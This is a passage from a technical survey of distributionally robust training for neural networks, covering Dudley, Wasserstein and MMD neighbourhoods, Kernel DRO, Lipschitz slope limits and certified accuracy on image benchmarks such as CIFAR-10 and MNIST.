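Both new methods beat the older robust ones in every accuracy column, but they take about three times as long to run as separate ascent. Under AutoAttack, ICNN-DRO is almost nine points more accurate than separate ascent. Its Monge gap is also several thousand times smaller, as expected from the theory. Generating the attack with an unconstrained network gave worse results than separate ascent, so using a second network does not by itself explain the gain.

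The results for natural changes are less favourable. Ordinary training is still the best method by more than four points on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set with the same classes. A distributional guarantee against worst-case changes evidently does not imply better accuracy on newly collected photographs. On corrupted images, the new methods beat ordinary training by about one point on average, mainly because they are more accurate when the corruption is severe.

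None of these networks has a certificate. A better search finds a larger gain for the adversary, but the true maximum may be higher, and AutoAttack can only show that particular attacks fail. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a better search helps training. For losses that are convex in the parameters, they bound the learner's excess risk by an optimisation error plus the average shortfall of the attacks used in training.

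### A law of robustness

The Lipschitz bound also limits how smooth a model can be if it fits noisy data. Suppose a model $f$ reproduces every training label exactly, so that its average training loss $|f(x)-y|$ is zero. Suppose also that the labels contain enough noise to give every predictor an expected loss of at least $\sigma$ on new data. If the Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the training sample contains the true distribution, then

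$$\sigma\;\le\;\sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[h]\;\le\;0+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Lip}(h),$$

and so $\mathrm{Lip}(h)\ge\sigma/\varepsilon$. More training data allow a smaller radius and therefore force the model to be steeper. In high dimensions the effect is tiny, however. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite a rate of $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ for the radius with $d$ input features. With 784 pixels and 60,000 images, the factor $n^{1/(d+1)}$ in the bound on the slope is only 1.014.

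This simple bound is weak because Wasserstein-1 accounts for every Lipschitz function, while a network of limited size can represent only some of them. *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (Husain and Balle, 2021) uses a Wasserstein ball to derive a lower bound that depends on the model class. It applies to any class with bounded Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well its functions can match random labels. For two-layer networks with $k$ neurons and bounded weights, the bound implies that fitting $n$ generic examples requires a Lipschitz constant at least of order $\sqrt{n/k}$. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj had conjectured this rate in 2020 without the limit on the weights.

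Ignoring constants, a network with 600 neurons fitted to 60,000 examples has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10, and reducing it to 1 takes about one neuron per example. A Lipschitz or Dudley penalty does not remove this limit, so if the network is too small, the penalty can flatten its loss only by making it fit the training data less closely.

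## Kernel penalties from the maximum mean discrepancy

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses test functions defined by a kernel. This makes the distance between two samples easy to compute, but many losses have no finite norm in the kernel's function space.

### Computing the distance

The Gaussian kernel scores the similarity of two points on the real line as

$$k(x,y)=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-y)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

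It equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth $\sigma$. With one point fixed at $x_i$, the kernel is a bell-shaped bump $k(x_i,\cdot)$. The kernel's function space $\mathcal H$ contains all weighted sums of such bumps and the limits of these sums. A sum $f=\sum_i a_i k(x_i,\cdot)$ has squared norm

$$\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal H}^2=\sum_{i,j}a_ia_j\,k(x_i,x_j).$$

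For $\sigma=1$, a single bump has norm 1. A bump at 1 minus a bump at 3 has squared norm $2-2e^{-2}\approx1.73$.

The inner product that belongs to this norm satisfies $\langle f,k(x,\cdot)\rangle=f(x)$, so taking it with a bump evaluates the function at the bump's centre. Averaging the bumps over a distribution gives its mean embedding $\mu_P=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[k(x,\cdot)]$, and then $\mathbb{E}_P[f]=\langle f,\mu_P\rangle$. The gap between two averages is $\langle f,\mu_P-\mu_Q\rangle$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its largest value over functions of norm at most 1 is $\lVert\mu_P-\mu_Q\rVert_{\mathcal H}$. Expanding the square gives

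$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x,x'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $y,y'$ from $Q$.

For the samples $\{0,1\}$ and $\{0,3\}$ with $\sigma=1$, the average similarity is 0.803 within the first sample, 0.506 within the second and 0.438 between them. The squared MMD is $0.803+0.506-2\times0.438\approx0.432$, so the MMD is 0.66. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the same samples is 1 and the Dudley distance is 0.5. Computing the MMD between two samples of $n$ points takes on the order of $n^2$ kernel evaluations and no optimisation, whereas computing the Dudley distance requires a search over test functions or transport plans.

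### The norm of the loss as a penalty

If the loss $h$ lies in $\mathcal H$, the basic inequality gives, for every $Q$ within MMD $\varepsilon$ of $P$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[h]-\mathbb{E}_P[h]=\langle h,\mu_Q-\mu_P\rangle\le\varepsilon\lVert h\rVert_{\mathcal H}.$$

This is the bound of Staib and Jegelka. The embedding $\mu_P+\varepsilon h/\lVert h\rVert_{\mathcal H}$ would attain it, but this function need not be the embedding of any probability distribution. For example, if $P$ puts all its mass at 0 and the loss is the bump $k(0,\cdot)$, the loss is already at its maximum, so the true penalty is 0, but the bound adds $\varepsilon$. The bound is loose here because attaining it would require the embedding $(1+\varepsilon)k(0,\cdot)$, which corresponds to a mass of $1+\varepsilon$ at 0, and a probability distribution has a total mass of only 1.

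### A generalisation bound for ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression fits a predictor $m$ from $\mathcal H$ by least squares, with a penalty on its norm. Staib and Jegelka assume that the labels follow a target function $g$ exactly, so the loss is $(m-g)^2$. Their bound then depends on the norm of a squared function. This is a problem even for the simplest predictor with a Gaussian kernel, a single Gaussian bump, because its square is a narrower bump that lies outside $\mathcal H$.

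They solve this by measuring products with the smaller bandwidth $\sigma/\sqrt2$, and prove that

$$\lVert mg\rVert_{\sigma/\sqrt2}\le\lVert m\rVert_\sigma\,\lVert g\rVert_\sigma,$$

where the subscript gives the bandwidth. Suppose $m$ and $g$ have norm at most $\Lambda$. Expanding the square gives three terms, $m^2$, $g^2$ and $-2mg$, so the loss has norm at most $4\Lambda^2$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true distribution lies within $\varepsilon=(2+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta)})/\sqrt n$ of a sample of size $n$. Multiplying the two gives

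$$\text{true risk}\;\le\;\text{training risk}+\frac{8\Lambda^2}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log(1/\delta)}2}\Big)$$

for all such predictors at once. The standard bound has the same form, with half the coefficient on the last square root. For $\Lambda=1$, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the added term is 0.178, compared with 0.129 for the standard bound. The new proof therefore doesn't improve the guarantee, but it derives the guarantee from robustness.

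It also suggests a different regulariser. The usual penalty is $\lVert m\rVert_\sigma^2$, but the proof uses $\lVert m^2\rVert_{\sigma/\sqrt2}$, which is never larger. For a bump at 1 minus a bump at −1, with $\sigma=1$, the usual penalty is 1.73 and the new one is 1.22. Staib and Jegelka compared the two penalties on synthetic data with this function as the target, using 1,000 training points with noise variance 0.01 in one setting and 100 points with noise variance 1 in the other. In both, the new penalty gave a lower error when its weight was well tuned, and the error rose more slowly when the weight was too small. This is one experiment in one dimension, on a target that lies in the function space by construction.

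### The link to variance

For models outside kernel methods, Staib and Jegelka restrict the adversary to reweighting the $n$ training examples. If $K$ is the matrix of kernel values between examples and $w$ the new weights, the squared MMD is $(w-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1)^\top K(w-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1)$. As long as no weight has to become negative, the worst case has a closed form. When the bandwidth is so small that $K$ is the identity matrix, the penalty becomes

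$$\varepsilon\sqrt n\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_P(h)}.$$

MMD robustness with a suitable kernel is therefore at least as strong as penalising the standard deviation of the loss.

The formula also shows that a very small bandwidth can make the penalty large. Suppose a classifier errs on 4% of its training examples, and take the radius from the ridge regression bound with 95% confidence, $\varepsilon\approx4.45/\sqrt n$. The factors of $\sqrt n$ cancel, and the worst-case error is $0.04+4.45\times0.196\approx0.91$ for every sample size. The kernel is close to zero between distinct points, so the adversary can shift almost all the weight to the misclassified examples.

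Staib and Jegelka concede that neither of their two methods is general-purpose. The bound with $\lVert h\rVert_{\mathcal H}$ applies to new data but is hard to compute. The reweighting formula is easy to compute, but as with other neighbourhoods that only reweight the data, it does not bound the loss on new data.

### Losses outside the function space

The loss $h(x)=\exp(-x^2/2s^2)$ is a bump of height 1 and width $s$. For a Gaussian kernel with $\sigma=1$, a Fourier calculation gives $\lVert h\rVert_{\mathcal H}^2=s^2/\sqrt{2s^2-1}$ when $s>1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$. The norm is infinite otherwise.

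| Width $s$ | Kernel norm | $\mathrm{osc}(h)/2+\mathrm{Lip}(h)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | infinite | 1.37 |
| 0.8 | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 2.66 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 8.41 | 0.51 |

The last column gives the size that the Dudley penalty uses. It grows slowly as the bump narrows, while the kernel norm becomes infinite at a width only slightly below the bandwidth. The kernel norm also grows without limit as $s$ grows, even though the loss approaches the constant 1, which no adversary can exploit. This happens because non-zero constants lie outside the space. Adding a positive constant to the kernel solves this second problem by bringing constant functions into the space, and it leaves the MMD unchanged because the added constant cancels in the formula.

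The first problem arises with neural networks, whose losses may lie outside the Gaussian space. Every function in this space is infinitely differentiable, so the kinks of a ReLU network generally put its loss outside. The loss of a network with smooth units may also lie outside, because functions in this space have power series that converge everywhere, while the series of $\tanh x$, a common smooth unit, converges only for $|x|<\pi/2$.

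Staib and Jegelka point out that the Gaussian kernel is universal, so functions in its space can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired. One can then apply the bound to an approximation $h'$ and add the approximation error. But if $h$ lies outside the space, the norm of $h'$ must grow without limit as the error shrinks to zero, so the penalty may become too large to be useful before the approximation is good.

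### Kernel DRO

A usable bound only needs a kernel function that lies above the loss, not one that matches it everywhere. Zhu, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use this to train against an MMD neighbourhood:

$$\min_{\theta,\;b\in\mathbb R,\;f\in\mathcal H}\;b+\mathbb{E}_P[f]+\varepsilon\lVert f\rVert_{\mathcal H}\quad\text{subject to}\quad h_\theta(z)\le b+f(z)\ \text{for all }z.$$

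Every permitted pair $(b,f)$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, as in Husain's identity, where $f$ is the part of the loss measured by its norm. Zhu and colleagues prove that the infimum of these bounds equals the worst-case risk if the data space is closed and bounded and the loss is continuous (a slightly weaker condition is enough).

In the earlier example with the data and the bump both at 0, setting $b=1$ and $f=0$ gives the exact worst-case risk, 1. The method also handles the bump of width 0.7, which has no finite norm, because the bump of width 1 lies above it and has norm 1. If all the data are at 2 and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the worst-case risk is therefore at most $0.135+0.1=0.235$. A better $f$ might lower this bound.

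The choice of kernel determines which distributions the neighbourhood contains. The kernel $xy$ compares only means, so all normal distributions with mean 0 are at distance zero from one another, whatever their variance. With the kernel $(1+xy)^2$ and radius zero, the neighbourhood contains every distribution with the same mean and variance as the data, as in Scarf's stock problem. For a Gaussian kernel, a radius of $\sqrt2$ is enough to cover all distributions, since the kernel is never negative. Zhu and colleagues give a radius of 2.

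### Enforcing the constraint

The condition $h_\theta\le b+f$ must hold at every possible data point, and checking it only at the training data can fail badly. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one data point at 0, the loss $\max\{0,|\theta+z|-1\}$, $\sigma=\sqrt2$ and $\varepsilon\approx1.12$. If the constraint is imposed only at 0, the programme returns $\theta=0$ and a worst-case risk of 0. But moving half the mass to 2 stays within the radius $\varepsilon$ and gives an average loss of 0.5. Moving all the mass there is also allowed and gives a loss of 1.

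For small problems, one can enforce the constraint at a chosen set of points and build $f$ from kernel functions centred at those points and at the data. This gives a convex programme if the loss is convex in $\theta$. Its value may be below the true worst-case risk because the adversary can use only the chosen points.

For neural networks, they approximate $f$ by a weighted sum of randomly chosen cosine waves, whose norm is the length of the weight vector. Each training step does the following:

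- It draws a batch of training data and a separate set of points from across the data space.
- It estimates the average amount by which the loss exceeds $b+f$ at those points.
- It updates $\theta$, $b$ and $f$ together, to reduce either this excess or the objective.

### Experiments with Kernel DRO

The first test was a least squares problem whose coefficients depend on one uncertain number $z$ between −1 and 1. Zhu and colleagues trained on 10 values drawn from $[-0.5,0.5]$ and tested on wider ranges, up to $[-2.5,2.5]$, over 10 trials. The performance of ordinary training deteriorated quickly as the test range widened. Worst-case optimisation over all $z$ was the most robust but did worse when the test range matched the training range. Kernel DRO performed between the two.

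With $\varepsilon=0.5$, the test loss began to exceed the computed bound when the test range reached about $[-1.25,1.25]$. The MMD between training and test data also passed 0.5 at that point, which Zhu and colleagues present as empirical support for the theory. However, the method enforced its constraint only on $[-1,1]$, so the guarantee stopped applying when the test range grew beyond that interval, before the MMD passed 0.5.

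They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST. They used $\varepsilon=0.5$, 500 random cosine waves and 3,000 sampled points for the constraint, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.5. Against gradient attacks on 500 test images, the ordering was similar:

| Training method | Error on clean images | Error under large attacks |
|---|---|---|
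| Ordinary training | low | highest |
| Kernel DRO | slightly higher | intermediate |
| Pointwise adversarial training | highest | lowest |

These results show a trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness on an easy task. They do not certify the network, because 3,000 points cannot show that an inequality holds throughout a 784-dimensional region. Zhu and colleagues say they did not aim to show that one algorithm is superior.

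### Robust Bayesian ambiguity sets

The same approach works when $P$ is a fitted model instead of the training sample. Bayesian methods average a model's predictions over the parameter values that are plausible given the data, and use the result as the centre of the neighbourhood. If the model family is wrong or the data contain outliers, this centre can be far from the true distribution, and the neighbourhood then needs a very large radius to include it.

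Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2025), in *Decision Making under Model Misspecification*, change the centre of the MMD ball instead. They reweight the data at random many times, find the model closest in MMD to each reweighted sample, and average the fitted models. They then solve the Kernel DRO programme with draws from this average in place of the training data. With high probability, the MMD between this average and the distribution that generated the data is at most that of the best model in the family plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. The best model's MMD is unknown in practice, so this bound does not fully settle the choice of radius.

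The experiments compared the method with Bayesian approaches based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence and with an MMD neighbourhood around the raw data. In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders stock before knowing demand and pays 3 for each unsold unit and 8 for each unit short. Each of the 100 runs used 20 observations.

- **Two-peaked demand, one-peaked model:** the Kullback–Leibler methods needed very large radii and made costly decisions. The neighbourhood around the raw data had a slightly lower average cost than the new method for most radii below 1, though a higher variance. With five products it did better on both.
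- **Outliers in the training data:** without outliers, one family of Kullback–Leibler methods did best. With 10% or 20% outliers, the new method had the best balance of average cost and variance.

In a portfolio problem with five assets and 100 observations, outliers had no visible effect on the new method but reduced the returns of the others. At 10% outliers, the neighbourhood around the raw data performed as well as the new method once its radius reached 0.2. The robust centre therefore matters most when the radius is small, and it takes more computing time. The newsvendor cost grows without limit, so with a bounded kernel no function $b+f$ can lie above it on the whole real line. The computed worst case is finite only because the programme enforces the constraint at finitely many points.

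### Bandwidth and the Dudley metric

The bandwidth of a Gaussian kernel plays much the same role as the unit of length in the Dudley metric. The table gives the distance between a point mass and the changed distribution.

| Change | Dudley | MMD, $\sigma=0.01$ | MMD, $\sigma=1$ | MMD, $\sigma=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mass moves up by 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.41 | 0.100 | 0.0010 |
| 1% of the mass moves by 100 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.0089 |
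| Half moves up by 0.1, half down | 0.095 | 1.22 | 0.0086 | 0.0000009 |

With $\sigma=1$, the MMD resembles the Dudley metric in the first two rows. With $\sigma=100$, the distant outliers count as the larger change. A common rule, which Zhu and colleagues used in their least squares experiment, sets the bandwidth to the median distance between data points. Because the bandwidth then depends on the data, the same numerical radius corresponds to different changes for different datasets.

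The last row shows a difference that rescaling does not remove. The Dudley distance is the same whether the readings all move up or spread out in both directions, but at $\sigma=1$ the MMD is about a twelfth as large for spreading as for moving up. A V-shaped loss centred on the original readings rises by the same amount under both changes, but it is outside the Gaussian space because it has a kink.

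The two neighbourhoods are nested in one direction. On the real line, a function with kernel norm 1 has height at most 1 and slope at most $1/\sigma$, so

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)\le\Big(1+\frac1\sigma\Big)d_D(P,Q).$$

An MMD neighbourhood of radius $(1+1/\sigma)\varepsilon$ therefore contains the Dudley neighbourhood of radius $\varepsilon$, so Kernel DRO with the larger radius can protect against every change in the Dudley neighbourhood. Its penalty, $(1+1/\sigma)\,\varepsilon\lVert h\rVert_{\mathcal H}$, is never smaller than the Dudley penalty. No constant multiple of the MMD bounds the Dudley distance from above, because halving the displacement in the last row roughly halves the Dudley distance but quarters the MMD.

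## Training a neural network with a Dudley penalty

The Gaussian kernel norm is infinite for the losses of most ReLU networks. The Dudley penalty is finite for any loss that is bounded and has a finite slope, so it can go straight into a network's training objective:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_P[h_\theta]+\varepsilon\Big(\frac{\mathrm{osc}(h_\theta)}2+\mathrm{Lip}(h_\theta)\Big).$$

No published classifier seems to have been trained with this objective, although one may exist under another of the metric's names. The algorithm below therefore combines Husain's bound with published methods for limiting a network's slope, and its worked example is invented.

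The spread and the slope are both extremes over all possible inputs, not only those in the data. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2022), in *Pay attention to your loss*, note that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. In practice one has to use a bound or an estimate, and only an upper bound gives a certificate.

### The spread

Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It has no upper limit, because this probability can be arbitrarily close to 0. The simplest remedy is to clip the loss at a level $B$, which limits the spread to $B$ and never makes the loss steeper. Oberman and Calder (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Converge and Generalize*, instead add a small constant to the probability before taking the logarithm. They do this to limit the slope, but it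 also limits the spread, to at most 4.6 for a constant of 0.01 and 2.4 for a constant of 0.1.

With clipping and the bound $B$, the spread term is $\varepsilon B/2$ for all weights. Its gradient is zero, so training has the same gradient as with a Lipschitz penalty and produces the same network. The Dudley certificate is $\varepsilon B/2$ higher than the Lipschitz one, but it covers a larger neighbourhood.

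If no two inputs are more than $D$ apart, the spread for a given label is also at most $D\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$. When the loss has the same range for every label, one can use the smaller bound. For slopes below $B/D$, the penalty is then $\varepsilon(1+D/2)\,\mathrm{Lip}(h)$, which is still a Lipschitz penalty but with a larger weight. For MNIST, with $D=28$ and $B=2$, this applies only to slopes below 0.07.

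The highest loss in a batch minus the lowest could serve as a spread term with its own gradient. But other inputs may have losses outside this range, so the result is not a certificate. Minimizing this term would also push the lowest loss in the batch upwards, which is undesirable.

Clipping also gives any example whose loss exceeds $B$ a zero gradient, so a badly misclassified example no longer affects training through the average loss. One way to avoid this is to train on the unclipped loss, which is never lower than the clipped loss, and clip only when computing the certificate.

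### The slope

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_k$ and applies an activation function. The matrix's spectral norm $\lVert W_k\rVert$ is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU never increases distances. If $\ell$ is the loss as a function of the network's scores, then

$$\mathrm{Lip}(h)\le\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)\,\prod_k\lVert W_k\rVert.$$

For cross-entropy, $\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$ is at most $\sqrt2$. The slope measures how the loss changes with the input while the label stays fixed, which amounts to placing different labels infinitely far apart. The spread must be taken over all labels, because a Dudley adversary can still relabel a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the data.

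The product is a valid but often very loose bound. Oberman and Calder attribute this to the activation functions, which switch off many of the weights, and say that the bound can exceed the true Lipschitz constant by many orders of magnitude in deep networks. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) obtain a tighter upper bound by semidefinite programming in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, and either penalise it or keep it below a fixed limit throughout training. Neither approach works for standard transformers. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the attention layer has no finite Lipschitz constant because its input also determines the weights it applies to that input.

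Penalising the largest gradient of the loss with respect to any input in a batch takes less computation. It needs one extra gradient per example, rather than the one per class needed to penalise the slope of the scores. However, the largest gradient at the sampled points is only a lower bound on the loss's maximum slope, since the loss may be steeper elsewhere. Finlay, Calder and colleagues (2018), in *Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust*, warn that it can be a gross underestimate.

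### The algorithm

With a clipped loss and the product bound, training looks like this:

1. Compute the average clipped loss on a batch.
2. Estimate each layer's spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $W_k$ and its transpose. Multiply the estimates together and by $\mathrm{Lip}(\ell)$ to get $\hat L$.
3. Update the weights using the gradient of the average loss plus $\varepsilon\hat L$.
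4. After training, replace the estimated norms with proved upper bounds to get $L$, and report the average loss plus $\varepsilon(B/2+L)$.

The last step is necessary because power iteration approaches the norm from below. Brau and colleagues point out that stopping it early makes the certificate too optimistic, and they mention Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. They also describe a formal check that found exploitable flaws in the reference code for GloRo, a certified training method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images against changes of Euclidean length up to 1.58, but attacks within that length succeeded on an even larger share.

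### A two-layer network

Let a network with two inputs and two hidden units have the score

$$F(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)-2,$$

whose sign gives the predicted class. The hidden layer has norm 2 and the output weights $(1,2)$ have norm $\sqrt5$. The loss is the hinge loss clipped at 2, $h=\min\{2,\max\{0,\,1-yF(x)\}\}$, which changes at a rate of at most 1 with the score. Put all the data at $x=(0.4,-0.1)$ with label $y=-1$. The score is −1.2 and the loss is 0. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the spread term is 0.1, and the total depends on how one measures the slope.

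| Source of the slope | Slope | Average loss plus penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss at the data point | 0 | 0.100 |
| Gradient of the score at the data point | 2 | 0.300 |
| Exact slope, with both hidden units on | 2.83 | 0.383 |
| Product of layer norms | 4.47 | 0.547 |

An adversary can move 16.8% of the mass to $(1,0.5)$, where the loss is 2. This changes the distribution by a Dudley distance of 0.1 and raises the average loss to 0.336, above the totals in the first two rows. The gradients at the data point don't reflect the steep region because the second hidden unit is off at that point. The example is also classified with a margin above 1, which alone makes the loss gradient zero. A well-trained network classifies most of its training data with such a margin, so a penalty on sampled loss gradients has the least effect when training has gone well.

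In one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.5, only the penalty changes the weights, because the loss is flat at the data point. The hidden weight falls from 2 to 1.89 and the output weights become $(0.96,1.91)$. The product of norms drops to 4.03, the exact slope to 2.63 and the Dudley certificate to 0.503. A Lipschitz penalty would give the same weights, with a Wasserstein certificate of 0.403.

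The product also depends on how scale is divided between the layers. Setting both the hidden and output weights to $\sqrt2$ gives the same function $F$, but the product is then 2.83, the exact slope. Some of the early reduction in the product may therefore come from balancing the layers, without changing what the network computes.

### Early experiments with gradient penalties

The first experiments with Lipschitz penalties on networks used sampled gradients. Oberman and Calder illustrated the Lipschitz penalty on one-dimensional data with 10% of the labels wrong. Penalizing the largest slope corrected the errors, while penalizing the average squared gradient was less effective.

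Finlay and colleagues used two penalties on CIFAR-10, one on the average gradient norm in each batch and one on the largest. To first order, the average penalty has the same effect as adversarial training with a single gradient step. The table gives percentage errors, with attacks of Euclidean length 0.1.

| Training | Clean error | Error under attack | Largest loss gradient on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
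| Ordinary | 4.07 | 53.98 | 85.2 |
| Average penalty, weight 0.01 | 3.58 | 13.54 | 32.1 |
| Same, with largest-gradient penalty, weight 0.1 | 4.13 | 12.52 | 4.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the average. Adding the Lipschitz penalty cut the largest measured gradient by a factor of eight, but reduced the error under attack by only one percentage point. The penalty helped more on CIFAR-100, where the error under attack fell from 53.8% to 46.8% and the clean error barely changed. The networks were much weaker against attacks that change every pixel by up to 8/255, with an error above 90%, compared with 54.2% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, which had trained on such attacks.

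### Networks with a built-in slope limit

Since 2018, much of the work on certificates has moved to networks whose slope is at most 1 by construction. Béthune and colleagues show that these networks can still represent complicated classifiers, because dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network that makes the same decisions. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which requires a very irregular decision boundary.

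By the same argument, a low slope makes a classifier robust only if the scores are also far apart. If the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin $M$ and the scores have Lipschitz constant $L$, no change to the input of Euclidean length below $M/(L\sqrt2)$ can alter the prediction. Brau and colleagues show an image on which an ordinary network's margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies its prediction for the same image up to a distance of 0.24.

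The choice of loss determines how large the margins are. Béthune and colleagues vary a temperature that multiplies the scores inside the cross-entropy. The higher the temperature, the more the loss favours accuracy over large margins. With suitable settings, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also prove that without a limit on the slope, driving the cross-entropy to zero makes the Lipschitz constant grow without bound.

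One can limit the slope by penalising each matrix's departure from orthogonality, by computing the weights with a formula that always gives a norm of at most 1, or by changing the optimiser so that every step keeps the matrix orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths, which keeps the product bound fairly tight. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses the modified optimiser and replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image features. The table compares its networks on CIFAR-10 with two predecessors, LiResNet (2023) and BRONet (2025). LiResNet is the published method closest to the algorithm above, since it estimates layer slopes by power iteration and penalises their product. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated length.

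| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | at 72/255 | at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, with generated images | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At similar size, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 to 3.4 points higher than BRONet's. The much larger gain in the last row also depends on extra training images from a diffusion model. Without them, making the network larger eventually lowered certified accuracy.

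On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters had 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million parameters and generated images in its training data, had 40.7% certified accuracy at the same radius. LipNeXt's advantage is clearer at radius 1, where it certified 22.4% and LiResNet certified 14.2%. LipNeXt trains in low-precision arithmetic, and Brau and colleagues caution that its slope limit then depends on the numerical accuracy of the whole pipeline.

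These published figures also yield Dudley certificates, without any retraining. Let $r(x,y)$ be the margin of the correct class divided by a bound on the margin's slope, so that $r$ itself has slope at most 1. For a chosen length $r_0$, the loss $\min\{1,\max\{0,\,1-r/r_0\}\}$ has a spread of at most 1 and a slope of at most $1/r_0$. It equals 1 on every misclassified input and 0 on every input with a certified radius of at least $r_0$. If $A(r_0)$ is the certified accuracy at $r_0$, the basic inequality gives

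$$\text{accuracy under }Q\;\ge\;A(r_0)-\varepsilon\Big(\frac12+\frac1{r_0}\Big)$$

for every $Q$ within Dudley distance $\varepsilon$ of the test set. For the largest LipNeXt network on CIFAR-10, the guaranteed accuracies in per cent are as follows.

| $r_0$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ | $\varepsilon=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 74.1 | 43.8 |
| 72/255 | 64.6 | 48.4 |
| 108/255 | 52.9 | 41.5 |

Each entry is a valid guarantee, so one can take the best in each column. A radius of 0.01 allows an adversary to replace 0.5% of the test images with anything, or to shift every image by about 0.01. The spread term lowers the guarantee by only half a percentage point, since the Wasserstein guarantee at the same radius is 74.6%. Almost all of the loss in accuracy comes from the slope, so a network trained for large certified radii is already close to the goal of training with a Dudley penalty.

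### Penalising the distance between features

Another recipe applies the metric to the network's internal features. Let $\varphi$ be the part of the network before its final classifier, and let $P'$ be the data after an attack. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_P[h_\theta]+\beta\,d_{\mathcal F}\big(\varphi(P),\varphi(P')\big),$$

where $\varphi(P)$ is the distribution of the features and $\beta$ is a weight. The hope is that a classifier that works on clean features also works on attacked ones if the two distributions are close.

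The comparison between clean and attacked features must include the labels. Suppose cat and dog images are equally common, and an attack gives every cat image the features of a dog and every dog image the features of a cat. The overall distribution of features does not change, so every IPM between clean and attacked features is zero, yet the classifier is wrong on every image. Comparing clean and attacked features separately for each class avoids this problem.

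With labels included, the basic inequality bounds the increase in average loss. For example, if the final classifier's loss has spread 1 and slope 1 as a function of the features, and the Dudley distance is 0.05, the average loss rises by at most 0.075. But the distance is measured for one particular attack. In the two-layer network above, an attack that only lowers $x_2$ leaves the hidden features at $(0.8,0)$, so the penalty is zero. Moving the same input to $(1,0.5)$ changes the features to $(2,0.5)$ and raises the loss from 0 to 2. Training on more attacks extends the guarantee only to those attacks, and only on the data used to measure the distance.

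A limit on the slope of $\varphi$ removes this restriction. Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, prove that if $\varphi$ has slope at most $L$ and the final classifier's decision is stable within a distance $r$ of the features, the whole network's decision is stable within $r/L$ of the input. However, their training only encourages this limit. For each training image, they draw one neighbour by adding random noise and penalise the network if the features of the two images are farther apart than $L$ times the distance between the images. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) acknowledges that this kind of training penalises violations at the sampled neighbours but does not guarantee a limit on the slope.

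Khalid and Paaßen combined the penalty with a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest learned prototype. Clean accuracy was about 98% on MNIST and about 70% on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The combination was consistently more accurate than either part alone under the only attack tested, a single gradient step. Khalid and Paaßen consider the robustness on the two colour datasets unsatisfactory, because changes that a person would ignore still alter the prediction.

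### Computing the Dudley and flat metrics

The penalty on the loss can be calculated without computing a distance between distributions, but feature penalties require that distance, as does checking whether new data lie within the radius of a certificate.

For two samples $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $y_1,\dots,y_m$, the Dudley distance is the value of a linear programme, an approach that goes back to Sriperumbudur and colleagues. The unknowns are the test function's values at the sample points, its slope $L$ and its height $M$:

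$$\max_{f,L,M}\;\frac1n\sum_i f(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_j f(y_j)$$

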